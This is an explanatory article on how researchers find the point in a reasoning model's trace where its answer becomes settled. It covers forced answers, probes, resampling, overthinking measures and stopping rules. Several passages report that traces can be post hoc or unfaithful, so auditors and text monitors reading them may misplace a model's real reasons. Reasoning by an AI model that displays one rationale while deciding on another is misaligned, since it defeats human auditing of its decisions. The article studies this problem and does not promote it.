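# When a Reasoning Model's Answer Is Settled, and How to Find That Point in Its Trace

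## Reasoning traces and the idea of a settled answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out working before it answers. Given a physics problem, it may set up an equation, solve it and recheck a doubtful step before writing its reply to the user. The working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the reply contains the final answer. Traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that these models read and write.

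The final answer is often available well before the trace ends. Since 2023, researchers have tried to work out when a model's answer is settled and which parts of the trace helped settle it.

### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. It takes in everything written so far, including the question, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing e^z, for a token with score z, by the sum of e^z over all the tokens. If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again.

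The trace and the answer both come out of this loop. The programmer Armin Ronacher stresses in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that a trace is ordinary text that developers train the model to set apart with special marker tokens. DeepSeek-R1 writes its trace between an opening and a closing "think" tag. OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss uses two labelled channels, "analysis" for the trace and "final" for the answer, as described in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. A program outside the model uses the markers to decide what to show the user.

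Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the trace can influence the answer. But Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the trace comes before the answer but does not necessarily cause it.

A sample problem in SpaceXSI's *Reasoning*, the documentation for the Grok models, shows the difficulty. A projectile leaves a 45-metre cliff at 30 metres per second, 37 degrees above the horizontal, and the model has to find its speed on impact, taking g as 10. The text uses conservation of energy to get v² = 900 + 900 = 1,800, which gives a speed of about 42.4 metres per second. It then addresses the launch angle, the one given number it has not used, finding that the angle makes no difference. It confirms that this makes sense and restates the result as a general formula, without changing the speed.

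The answer may have been settled before the line where 42.4 first appears, though that line is the obvious place to put the decision. Once the text reached 1,800, only a square root remained, and the choice of method had arguably fixed the result even earlier. The model might even have given 42.4 without a trace. Reading the text more closely will not show which of these is true. Even if the answer was settled early, the later checks were not necessarily useless, since they might have found an error.

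### Where the evidence comes from

The simplest evidence is the text of the trace. A person, or a second language model called a text monitor, reads the trace up to some point and judges what answer, if any, it has indicated.

An experimenter can also cut the trace at that point and make the model answer immediately. The part of the trace that is kept is called a prefix, and the reply is called a forced answer. On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, which give a degree of support for each option as well as a single choice.

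Other evidence comes from inside the model. A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers at a given layer and token are called activations, and the model converts only the last layer's activations into token probabilities. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from the activations, in this case the coming answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, recorded the activations at every layer and token of the responses they collected, and trained probes to predict the option that the model would finally choose. A probe's output is also a probability, but it is the classifier's estimate and can differ from the probability that the model itself would give to the same option if forced to answer.

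Finally, the experimenter can use resampling, which means letting the model continue many times from the same prefix and counting the answers it reaches. The continuations differ because the software draws tokens at random. If 95 of 100 continuations end at option B, the rest of the trace is unlikely to change the answer. If they split evenly between B and C, the answer is not yet settled.

These kinds of evidence can conflict. Boppana and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 a multiple-choice question about what the term "New World Order" had meant. The model begins its trace by writing that it needs to recall the term, then goes through all four options three times. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 percent before the trace began, and the three rounds did not change that.

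### What depends on the date

Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose between two drugs, and an auditor later reviews one of its recommendations. The eighth paragraph of the trace discusses an interaction with the patient's other medication, and the auditor takes that paragraph to be the reason for the choice. If the model recommends the same drug when cut off after the second paragraph, and at every later cut, the auditor has probably picked the wrong paragraph. That discussion may have confirmed the choice, but the model had already made it. A text monitor that searches traces for the source of a bad decision can make the same mistake. Boppana and colleagues likewise conclude that where a model encodes its answer well before the text reflects it, the trace may be a poor basis for auditing why the model decided as it did.

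Customers also pay for the tokens a model writes after its answer is settled, at the same rate as the reasoning tokens before them. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens at the output rate, and in a sample usage record in its guide, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens, or 86 percent, are reasoning tokens. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, customers pay for the full trace even when the company returns none of it. Google also bases its price for Gemini on the full trace, though its programming interface returns only a summary.

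Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, the researchers' plain-language account of the experiments, acknowledges that a model may do well to keep reasoning when it is already confident, if accuracy is the only goal. The extra reasoning becomes wasteful once token use matters too.

### The early-answering test of 2023

The forced answer comes from a test that Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic called early answering. They wanted to know whether a model's stated reasoning was faithful, meaning that it accurately represented the process behind the answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful if it is post hoc, written after the model's conclusion is already fixed.

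The researchers' main model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. It was a chat assistant of its day, and it wrote a trace because the prompt began its reply with an instruction to think step by step. They collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89 percent had three to six. The researchers then gave the model increasingly long parts of each trace, starting with none of it and adding one sentence at a time, and asked each time for the single most likely answer. They counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the complete trace.

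Plotting the rate of agreement against the share of the trace the model had seen gives a curve, and Lanham and colleagues summarized each task by the area above it. The area would be zero if every cut, even the empty one, produced the final answer. A larger area means that the answer kept changing until later in the trace.

| Task | Subject | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
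|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
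| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

On the three science sets at the bottom, the full trace changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time. On AQuA, it changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time, and agreement with the final answer stayed low until the last two sentences. The accuracy figures partly explain this. A model that scores 96 percent without a trace has little left to work out, whereas 28 percent on AQuA is not far above chance for five options. Lanham and colleagues offered a similar explanation, that the model relies on the trace when it does poorly without one.

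LogiQA fits this pattern less well. Its traces changed the answer more than those of any task except AQuA, but they raised accuracy by only about one point. On HellaSwag, the model did worse with a trace than without one. A trace can evidently change an answer without improving it, so an answer that settles late doesn't prove that the reasoning was useful.

A second test supported the ranking. The researchers inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model write the rest of the trace from there, and checked whether the final answer changed. The order of the tasks was the same except that HellaSwag and MMLU swapped places. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied early answering and also found that, with ordinary step-by-step prompting, agreement with the final answer was high from early in the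 trace.

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes using a simpler version of the test, which compared only a model's answer with no trace and its answer with the full trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Addition problems gave a cleaner comparison because the researchers could set the difficulty by varying how many numbers the model had to add. The two answers agreed more often in larger models and less often on harder problems. The researchers concluded that larger and more capable models of that time gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, and that someone who needed a faithful explanation might be better off with a smaller model.

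The test gives only limited support for that conclusion. Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not independently observe the model's internal process, and an answer that stays the same without the trace shows only that the model didn't need the trace to reach it. The figures are also dated. A four-sentence trace can be cut at only five points, counting the empty trace and the full one, and the model was not trained to write the long, self-correcting traces that reasoning models now produce. The procedure has dated less, and Boppana and colleagues applied it to DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss three years later.

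### Which models outsiders can study

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. With open weights, a researcher can read the whole trace, cut it anywhere, restart the model from the cut and record the activations along the way. Boppana and colleagues worked with DeepSeek-R1-0528 (671 billion parameters), the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, and four smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, or trained to imitate it.

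The leading closed models give much less access to their traces. According to Anthropic's current documentation, which covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, no display setting returns the raw trace. Customers get either a summary or, by default, an empty field. Anthropic has become more restrictive over time. According to its earlier guide, *Extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full trace when the Claude 4 models had moved to summaries. OpenAI withholds the raw trace and offers optional summaries, according to a guide written when GPT-5.5 was its recommended model. Google does the same for the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. SpaceXSI returns the reasoning in encrypted form and shows summaries for grok-4.7.

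A summary of a reasoning trace is a poor substitute for the raw trace when finding when a model reached its answer. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, so the place where an answer first appears in it may not correspond to any particular place in the trace. The projectile example has the same weakness because it is a summary of Grok's reasoning. The raw trace may have contained more checks or reached 42.4 less directly.

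Forced answers and resampling face a further obstacle because both require the experimenter to give a prefix back to the model. Anthropic does not let customers edit the trace in the latest reply or drop part of it. Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests that supply the opening of the reply, which is the usual way to make a model continue from a chosen point. Customers cannot see activations either, since these never leave the company's servers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI could run all of these tests on their own models. Outsiders have to use open-weight models and cannot check for themselves how well the results apply to Claude or Grok.

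## Choosing which moment to date

Forcing a model to answer after every sentence of its trace produces a list of answers and probabilities. The experimenter then has to decide which change in the list counts as reaching the answer. Researchers have picked different changes, sometimes giving them nearly the same name, and the choice can move the identified point from the first tenth of a trace to the last.

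In an invented example, a model correctly gives 42 as its final answer to a problem. The experimenter forces the model to answer at eleven checkpoints in its trace and records the probability it gives to 42. Twenty percent of the way through the trace, the model writes that the answer might be 42, but that this looks like a sign error. At 90 percent, it writes that the answer is 42 and never takes this back.

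| Share of trace | Forced answer | Probability of 42 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17 | 0.10 | |
| 10% | 42 | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| 20% | 17 | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 30% | 17 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 40% | 42 | 0.85 | +0.60 |
| 50% | 42 | 0.88 | +0.03 |
| 60% | 42 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| 70% | 42 | 0.86 | −0.04 |
| 80% | 42 | 0.92 | +0.06 |
| 90% | 42 | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| 100% | 42 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

Six events in this trace could each count as the moment when the model reached its answer. In the rules below, a(k) is the forced answer at checkpoint k, and p(k) is the probability of 42 at that checkpoint.

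| Event | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First mention | The first step in which the model considers its final answer as a candidate | 20% |
| First correct forced answer | The smallest k for which a(k) is the correct answer | 10% |
| Settling point | The smallest k for which a(k) and every later forced answer equal the final answer | 40% |
| Largest one-step rise | The k for which p(k) − p(k−1) is greatest | 40% |
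| First threshold crossing | The smallest k for which p(k) is at least 0.90 | 60% |
| Stated conclusion | The first place where the model writes that its final answer is the answer, with no later retraction | 90% |

A researcher who goes by the first correct forced answer would report that 90 percent of the trace came after the answer, while one who goes by the stated conclusion would report 10 percent. Even changing the threshold rule from "at least 0.90" to "more than 0.90" would move the crossing from 60 to 80 percent of the way through the trace, which is also where the probability goes above 0.90 for good.

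### Considering an answer

The first mention of the final answer can be dated from the trace's text alone. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to find the best explanation for a set of clues, such as a patient's symptoms or the evidence in a mystery story. A separate model divided each trace into steps and marked the "anchoring point", the first step in which the model considers its final answer as a candidate. A step counts even if it only lists the answer or argues against it. The anchoring point's relative position is its step number divided by the total number of steps.

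Under this rule, a model that starts a multiple-choice question by listing all the options has already reached its anchoring point, whichever option it later chooses. Salimi and colleagues sometimes describe the measure in stronger terms. For example, they write that GPT-5.6-Luna commits to its answer earliest of three models, but they measured only that it mentions its eventual answer earliest. Across the three models, the average anchoring point was 0.50 for both correct and incorrect answers.

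Applying the rule also takes judgment. In one of the mysteries used by Salimi and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna has to identify who stole an autographed second base from a display case. One response names Mary Thornton as the thief in its first sentence. They present another as a late example, in which the culprit isn't named until the final step, but its first sentence also mentions Mary, as someone who helped clean up. In the second sentence she gets the keys and reopens the display case. The model marking the trace has to classify this as either suspicion already or just part of the story.

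The first mention also doesn't have to come before the other events. In the invented trace, the model gives 42 as a forced answer at 10 percent, before it has written anything about 42.

### Correct answers that don't last

A model may give the correct answer when forced to answer at one point in its trace, then give a wrong one at a later point. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) shows this in a trace by Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, on a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. When forced to answer after 1,235 tokens, the model gave 107. It gave 106 from a later prefix, then returned to 107. The forced answers matched the last one consistently only from 1,573 tokens onward.

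Stopping the model at 1,235 tokens would have given the right answer, but stopping it slightly later could have given the wrong answer, 106. This is fairly common. Brown and colleagues examined 12,013 checkpoints where Qwen3-4B's forced answer was correct, taken from its traces on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. At 851 of them, or 7 percent, a later forced answer was wrong. This percentage understates the problem because a trace that settles early contributes many stable checkpoints to the total. In 121 of 457 traces, or about a quarter, a correct forced answer was followed by a wrong one at least once.

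*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) draws the same distinction for long additions. Versions of the open-weight model Olmo-3-7B could often give the correct sum before any reasoning. They often got it wrong when cut off partway through a trace, but recovered near the end. Dalton cautions that this dip in accuracy does not mean the model had forgotten the sum, since a model interrupted in the middle of a column may give the number it was working on.

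Dating a trace by its first correct forced answer also requires an answer key. A trace that never produces a correct forced answer gets no date, so averages cover only the traces that produce one at some point. If the correct answer in the invented trace were 17 instead of 42, the date would be 0 percent, even though the reasoning would have led the model away from the correct answer.

### What "settled" means

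Finding the settling point requires no answer key, because the method compares the model's answers only with each other. Brown and colleagues work backwards from the end of the trace, using a rule they credit to Liu and Wang. E(a, b) is 1 if answers a and b are mathematically equivalent and 0 otherwise. The label for checkpoint j is the product of E(a(k), a(T)) over every checkpoint k from j onward, where a(k) is the forced answer at checkpoint k and a(T) is the forced answer at the end. A single mismatch makes the product zero for that checkpoint and all earlier ones.

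A single late mismatch can therefore make the settling point much later. Suppose the software could not read the forced answer at 80 percent of the invented trace. Brown and colleagues count an unreadable answer as a mismatch, so the settling point would move from 40 to 90 percent. Widely spaced checkpoints can make the settling point look too early, because the answer may change and change back between two of them. The Settle experiments used at most 40 checkpoints per trace.

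A settled answer can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues collected 1,000 traces for training, with 40,000 checkpoints in total. Of these checkpoints, 20,778 were stable, and at 689 of the stable ones, spread across 58 traces, the model had settled on a wrong answer. In a second collection that mixed in harder problems, the model had settled on a wrong answer at 4.8 percent of all checkpoints, compared with 1.6 percent in the original. Brown and colleagues still treat these as good places to stop, on the grounds that the rest of the trace uses tokens without correcting the answer.

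Dalton, by contrast, defines the "observed commitment boundary" as the earliest checkpoint from which every forced answer is correct, so a trace that settles on a wrong answer has no such boundary. On a problem the model gets right, the two rules give the same checkpoint.

The settling point can be known only once the trace is complete. In the invented trace, the forced answer is 42 at both 10 and 40 percent, and only the later checkpoints show that the first 42 was temporary and the second was not. Even then, "every later answer" covers only the answers the experimenter recorded. In the Settle training data, 45.9 percent of traces reached a limit of 8,192 tokens. For traces cut off by the limit, the settling point is measured against the answer forced there, and the model might have changed its answer if it had continued.

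### Dates from a confidence curve

Forced answers alone miss some changes in the model's confidence. Between 20 and 30 percent of the way through the invented trace, the probability of 42 rises slightly while the forced answer stays at 17. A confidence curve shows such changes, and researchers can date either its steepest step or the point where it passes a chosen level.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces after every sentence and measure the probability of whichever answer the model favors at that point, so the answer being measured can change from one cut to the next. They call the sentence that produces the largest one-step rise in this probability the commitment boundary, a term easily confused with Dalton's.

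Tracking the probability of whichever answer is favored, rather than of 42 alone, can change the date. Suppose that in the invented trace the model gave 17 a probability of 0.30 at the start and 0.70 at both 20 and 30 percent. The favored answer's probability would then be 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.70, and 0.85 at the first five checkpoints. Its largest rise would be 0.25, at 20 percent, where the model has just switched back to 17. The probability of 42 alone rises most at 40 percent.

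Scalena and colleagues also sort the cuts into stages, which would reveal a case like this. They set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no trace and the confidence with the full trace, here 0.30 + ½ × (0.97 − 0.30) = 0.635. At or below the threshold, the model has made no guess. Above it, the answer is a "mid-guess" if it differs from the answer after the full trace and a "final-guess" if it matches. With the invented figures, the cuts at 20 and 30 percent are mid-guesses, and those from 40 percent on are final-guesses.

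Misplaced boundaries may be rare. When Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b on problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the text up to the boundary reproduced the full-trace answer in every trace they kept. But every curve has a largest rise, even one that climbs slowly from start to finish, so the position of that rise means little without its size.

A threshold crossing is practical because a program can detect it while the model is writing, without an answer key, as long as the program tracks the currently favored answer. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) describes one such procedure, TRACE, which forces an answer after each reasoning step and computes a confidence from the token probabilities. It then combines the evidence from the last several steps and ends the trace when the best candidate's score passes the threshold.

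The weakness of this event is that someone has to choose the threshold. Brown and colleagues tested a small neural network that reads a model's activations and ends the trace when the network's output first crosses a threshold. On 144 problems, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9999 increased the average response length from 2,169 to 9,322 tokens and accuracy from 30 to 76 percent. The model and the problems were the same in both runs, so a date based on a threshold partly reflects the experimenter's choice.

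### Four measures called confidence

A value of 0.90 on a confidence curve can come from several kinds of measurement. The most direct is the probability of the forced answer, which indicates how strongly the model favors an answer if it must give one at that point. It doesn't measure the chance that the answer is correct or whether the model was ready to stop. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their forcing prompt pushes the model to commit when it might have continued deliberating.

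If the model's vocabulary splits numbers into digits, 42 and 47 both begin with the token 4, so a high probability for that token does not show which of the two the model favors. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces in which a different intermediate answer began with the same token as the final one. Such overlaps occurred at an average rate of 9 percent.

An experimenter can instead draw the forced answer repeatedly from the same prefix, perhaps 20 times, and count how many agree. This works even when the software does not report probabilities, and the experimenter can count 42 and 42.0 as the same answer. But it is less precise: if the true share is 85 percent, a count based on 20 draws has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. High agreement shows that the model answers consistently at that cut, but not that further reasoning would leave the answer unchanged. Resampling tests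 that directly because the model continues reasoning before it answers.

The meaning of a probe's output depends on what researchers trained the probe to predict. Boppana and colleagues' probes predict the model's final choice. Scalena and colleagues' probes estimate whether the model is at the no-guess, mid-guess or final-guess stage, so even a high-confidence estimate of "final guess" doesn't identify the answer.

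A probe can also pick up information that the model isn't using to produce its answer. Dalton trained probes to detect whether a column in an addition would receive a carried 1. The probes read the activations at the end of the question and were right 71 percent of the time for one version of Olmo and 74 percent for another, compared with 57 percent for always guessing the more common case. But shifting the activations along the direction the probe had found did not make the models favor the sum that a changed carry would produce. Dalton altered only one token at one layer, so the test could have missed a carry represented across several tokens or layers. Still, Dalton argues that early probe confidence alone is not evidence of commitment.

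Unlike the other measures here, words such as "I'm sure" and "perhaps" can be studied with access only to the model's text. They carry some information. Salimi and colleagues counted expressions of uncertainty in each step and found more of them around the middle of traces that ended in a wrong answer. But the words may not match the probabilities. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, Scalena and colleagues found that sentences after the commitment boundary often began with hedging language, even though the forced answer was almost always the final one by then. If the model in the invented trace wrote "wait, let me check" at both 20 and 70 percent, a reader could not tell that it had gone back to 17 at 20 percent and still favored 42 at 70 percent.

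## Finding the answer in the text of the trace

A researcher who has only the trace can still find where an answer first appears. The usual method is to split the trace into steps, extract any answer each step contains, and mark the first step whose answer matches either the correct answer or the model's final one. The stated conclusion can't come before that step and may come long after it.

### Splitting the trace and extracting answers

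*The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the whole trace that DeepSeek-R1 wrote when asked how many Rs are in "strawberry". The model numbers the letters from 1 to 10 and counts three Rs. It then recounts them several times, at one point writing, "But I thought strawberry has two Rs." A program looking for the digit 3 would stop too early, at "3. R(1)", the third item in the numbered list, where the model has counted only one R.

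Searching larger pieces of text can hide this kind of error. Dang and colleagues split traces at blank lines or at the words "Wait" and "But", which often introduce a recheck, and take the first piece that contains the final answer. If the pieces run from one "Wait" to the next, the false match and the completed count fall in the same piece, so the search still finds the right piece. But the two words also occur in ordinary reasoning. In a mathematics trace they reproduce, the "But" in "But s = d1 + d0" only introduces a line of algebra.

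*DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts a new step at every blank line. A program can do this without interpreting the text, but the steps may differ greatly in length. If a trace has three steps of 600 tokens followed by seven of 100, an answer at the end of the third step comes 30 percent of the way through the steps but 72 percent of the way through the tokens.

A second model can recognize answers that a keyword search would miss. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide traces into "sub-thoughts". Each sub-thought had to be self-contained and complete, and had to contain an answer. The first sub-thought therefore includes all the work before the first answer, however long. If that work fills half the trace and nine short checks follow, the answer appears in the first of ten sub-thoughts but halfway through the text.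 The second model can also fail. Zhang and colleagues dropped four samples from one task because of errors in parsing with Gemini.

In multiple-choice questions, searching for the first appearance of the answer's letter can place the model's decision too early or miss it. The first appearance is too early if the model lists every option at the start. The model may also argue for an option by describing its content and never write the letter. Dang and colleagues handle unwritten letters by treating a summarizing word or a word such as "Wait" as a sign that the model has reached a decision. But a "Wait" can also interrupt reasoning that has not yet reached one, which makes the estimated decision point too early.

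The researcher also has to choose which answer to look for. Dang and colleagues search for the final answer but describe the result as the point where the model first reaches the correct answer. The two are the same only when the final answer is correct. On KnowLogic, a set of four-option logic questions that may have several correct options, one of their models was right only 27 percent of the time, so most of the points found for that model mark where a wrong answer first appears.

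### How early the answer appears

*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, it counted the tokens up to the first correct answer and treated all later tokens as overthinking.

Tu and colleagues apply the same idea to steps, using a language model as judge to find the earliest step in which the correct answer appears. The median position, as a fraction of the trace's steps, was 0.327 for QwQ-32B and 0.427 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, both open-weight reasoning models. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell between them. They call the remaining share of the steps the overthinking ratio, which at these medians is 67 and 57 percent, respectively.

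The position varied widely from problem to problem in all three models. Tu and colleagues take this as a reason not to stop every trace at the same point. As with the first correct forced answer, this method can't assign a position to traces that never contain the correct answer.

The table below gives a similar calculation in tokens, using Dang and colleagues' results for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. CharCount is their own set of letter-counting questions, asked in English and Chinese. The last column divides one average by another, so long traces affect it more than short ones.

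| Task | Average length (tokens) | First appearance of the final answer (tokens) | Share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount, Chinese | 1,082 | 245 | 23% |
| AIME 2025 | 13,429 | 4,323 | 32% |
| AIME 2024 | 10,796 | 5,023 | 47% |
| CharCount, English | 541 | 259 | 48% |
| KnowLogic | 6,321 | 4,922 | 78% |

An answer's relative position in the trace can be misleading, because a low figure may reflect how much the model wrote after the answer rather than how quickly it got there. In the two letter-counting rows, the model reached its answer after about 250 tokens in both English and Chinese. It then wrote about 280 more tokens in English and 840 more in Chinese, which put the answer in the middle of the English trace but in the first quarter of the Chinese one.

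KnowLogic stands out at 78 percent. Its logic questions may require most of the trace to solve. The figure is less certain than the others, though, because KnowLogic is the multiple-choice set, where the program often had to infer a decision from indirect signs.

### Early candidates and late landings

An answer's first appearance is more informative when the model moves through a series of answers, each closer to the truth, than when it tries many competing ones. Zhang and colleagues found both kinds of trace. They collected responses from four open-weight models and used Gemini to label each sub-thought as confirming the previous answer, correcting it, trying a new approach or returning to an earlier path. They then drew each trace as a graph, with a node for every distinct answer, and combined the graphs of similar questions that had produced the same number of distinct answers.

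Traces with at least three distinct answers showed two patterns, depending on the model. Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest of the four models, followed a pattern called Explorer. Nearly every answer it proposed, from the first to the last, had a real chance of being correct. It could find the right answer early, move on to others, and either return to it or abandon it. The other three, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, followed a pattern called Late Landing. Their early answers were almost always wrong, and the correct answer usually came last, after which they checked it repeatedly.

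These patterns are averages, and the researchers removed infrequent answers and transitions before describing them, so a single trace may look quite different. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model, not the question, but only one model was an Explorer, so the comparison cannot show whether its size, training or something else was responsible.

The distinction matters because a model may abandon a correct answer after reaching it. Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy by number of sub-thoughts on a task that involves counting days over long periods. Qwen3-235B-A22B's accuracy was 63.25 percent after eight sub-thoughts and 62.05 percent after nine, but only 52.87 percent when it reasoned without interruption. The later sub-thoughts apparently led it away from correct answers more often than toward them. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 84.76, 85.06 and 83.84 percent,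 so the later sub-thoughts changed accuracy little.

### How a first guess can prolong the checking

The strawberry trace fits neither description well, because the model keeps rechecking an answer that it has derived correctly. Dang and colleagues attribute this to a guess that the model forms when it reads the question, before any reasoning. They argue that the model rechecks more when its reasoned answer conflicts with this guess.

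To measure the guess, they collected 64 forced answers per question before any reasoning, 16 from each of four prompts. For numerical questions, they computed the average absolute difference between these guesses and the final answer after reasoning, and for KnowLogic, the share of guesses that differed from the final answer. They then split the questions in half by the size of this conflict and compared response lengths between the two halves.

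In all 15 combinations of three models and five question sets, the responses were longer where the conflict was larger. The difference in length ranged from 14.6 percent, for QwQ-32B on English letter counting, to 43.1 percent, for the 14-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024.

Difficulty is an alternative explanation, since a hard question may produce both a poor guess and a long trace. Dang and colleagues respond that the text up to the first answer was about equally long whether the conflict was small or large, so the questions were probably about equally hard. This is some evidence against the difficulty explanation, but a question can have a short first solution and still need careful checking. They also report that DeepSeek-R1 was an exception, reaching its first answer sooner on the KnowLogic questions with the least conflict. The AIME comparison has a further weakness, because AIME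 answers are whole numbers up to 999 and a model that habitually guesses low will show a large conflict wherever the correct answer is large.

Dang and colleagues ran two experiments on the 14-billion-parameter model to test for causation, not just correlation. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the first answer appeared and let the model continue from its own reasoning. They had noticed that the model's attention to the question, the weight it gives the question's tokens when computing the next token, rose more than fourfold when it began rechecking.

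| Task | Reduction in text after the first answer | Accuracy with question (%) | Accuracy after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharCount, English | 31% | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| CharCount, Chinese | 36% | 73.4 | 72.9 |
| KnowLogic | 33% | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 54% | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 34% | 36.7 | 46.7 |

Accuracy fell slightly on the easy tasks and rose on the harder ones, mostly because the model no longer got stuck repeating the same passage. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, so the gains amount to one and three problems. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the guess, because a model without the question has less to check its work against and might stop sooner for that reason alone.

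The second experiment changed the guess. Dang and colleagues took 500 words whose letter counts the model had guessed well and trained it, one word at a time, on 50 rephrasings of a false statement about the count. The responses averaged 454.9 tokens, compared with 355.5 after training on false statements about other words. For 500 words whose counts the model had guessed badly, they trained it on true statements instead, which shortened the responses from 600.8 to 412.1 tokens. The comparison models also went through training, so the content of the statements probably caused the differences. This is good evidence that a wrong guess can lengthen checking, though only for letter counting in one fairly small model.

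The result matters for dating when an answer is settled, because an answer can appear in the text before the model has ruled out another. DeepSeek-R1 had counted three Rs long before it stopped mentioning two as a possible count. The trace alone doesn't show which number it would have given if it had been cut off in between.

### Whether the rest of the trace was useless

At the median position of 0.327, about two-thirds of the trace is still to come. Tu and colleagues call these later steps "potentially redundant" rather than wasted. One of the traces that Dang and colleagues reproduce shows why the qualification is needed.

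The problem, from AIME 2024, is to find the smallest base in which more than ten two-digit numbers have digits that add up to their square root. DeepSeek-R1 works out that each solution corresponds to a way of splitting the base minus one into two factors with no common divisor. For there to be more than ten solutions, the base minus one must therefore have at least four different prime factors. The smallest such number is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, which gives a base of 211, the correct answer.

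At that point, the model hasn't shown that 211 works. There are 16 ways to split 210, and some might fail the problem's other conditions. The model checks them and finds 15 valid numbers, which is enough. It then tries bases 61, 121, 31 and 106, and finds seven in each. These trials were redundant because the argument about prime factors had already ruled out the smaller bases. A judge that marks the first appearance of 211 would count both the necessary check and the redundant trials as overthinking. Dang and colleagues attribute the extra reflection to the model's initial guess of about 20. There is some support for this in the trace, where "211 is quite large" appears as a reason to look for something smaller.

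The correct answer can also appear early because the model lists candidates before choosing one. Suppose a model proposes five candidates in random order, one in each of the first five steps of a ten-step trace, and uses the other five steps to choose between them. The median first appearance of the correct answer would be step 3, a position of 0.3. That is close to the figure for QwQ-32B, even though this hypothetical model makes its choice entirely in the second half of the trace.

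The judge in such a study looks for an answer already known to be correct, while the model has to work out which of its candidates is correct. This difference caused a problem when Tu and colleagues trained a small neural network to detect from the model's activations when the first correct answer had passed. The network scored well on its training task, but further analysis showed that it had often learned to spot closing phrases such as "In conclusion". It could therefore end a trace at a wrong first conclusion that the model would have later corrected.

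Zhang and colleagues tested a stopping rule that needs no answer key. On the date-arithmetic task, they stopped a model once it had confirmed the same answer twice in a row. This halved the output length for both models. Accuracy rose from 52.87 to 62.23 percent for Qwen3-235B-A22B but fell from 83.84 to 68.90 percent for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B's early answers tended to be wrong, and it had presumably confirmed some of them twice before finding the mistake. Waiting for a third confirmation brought its accuracy back up to 80.18 percent, so checks that look redundant to someone who knows the answer added about 11 percentage points.

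Dang and colleagues tried a method from the 2+3 study that trains a model on traces cut soon after the first correct solution, with some reflection left in. On letter counting in Chinese, the 14-billion-parameter model's responses became about half as long, and its accuracy rose from 73.4 to 78.9 percent. On AIME 2024, a version trained on other mathematics problems wrote about a fifth less, and its accuracy fell from 63.3 to 50.0 percent. The drop amounts to only four problems out of 30, and the training itself may have caused part of it. Still, the experiment is no evidence that the text after a first correct answer can be dropped on hard problems.

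## Forcing an answer from a partial trace

An experimenter with access to DeepSeek-R1 can learn which count it would have given partway through the "strawberry" trace by stopping it there and making it answer.

### The procedure

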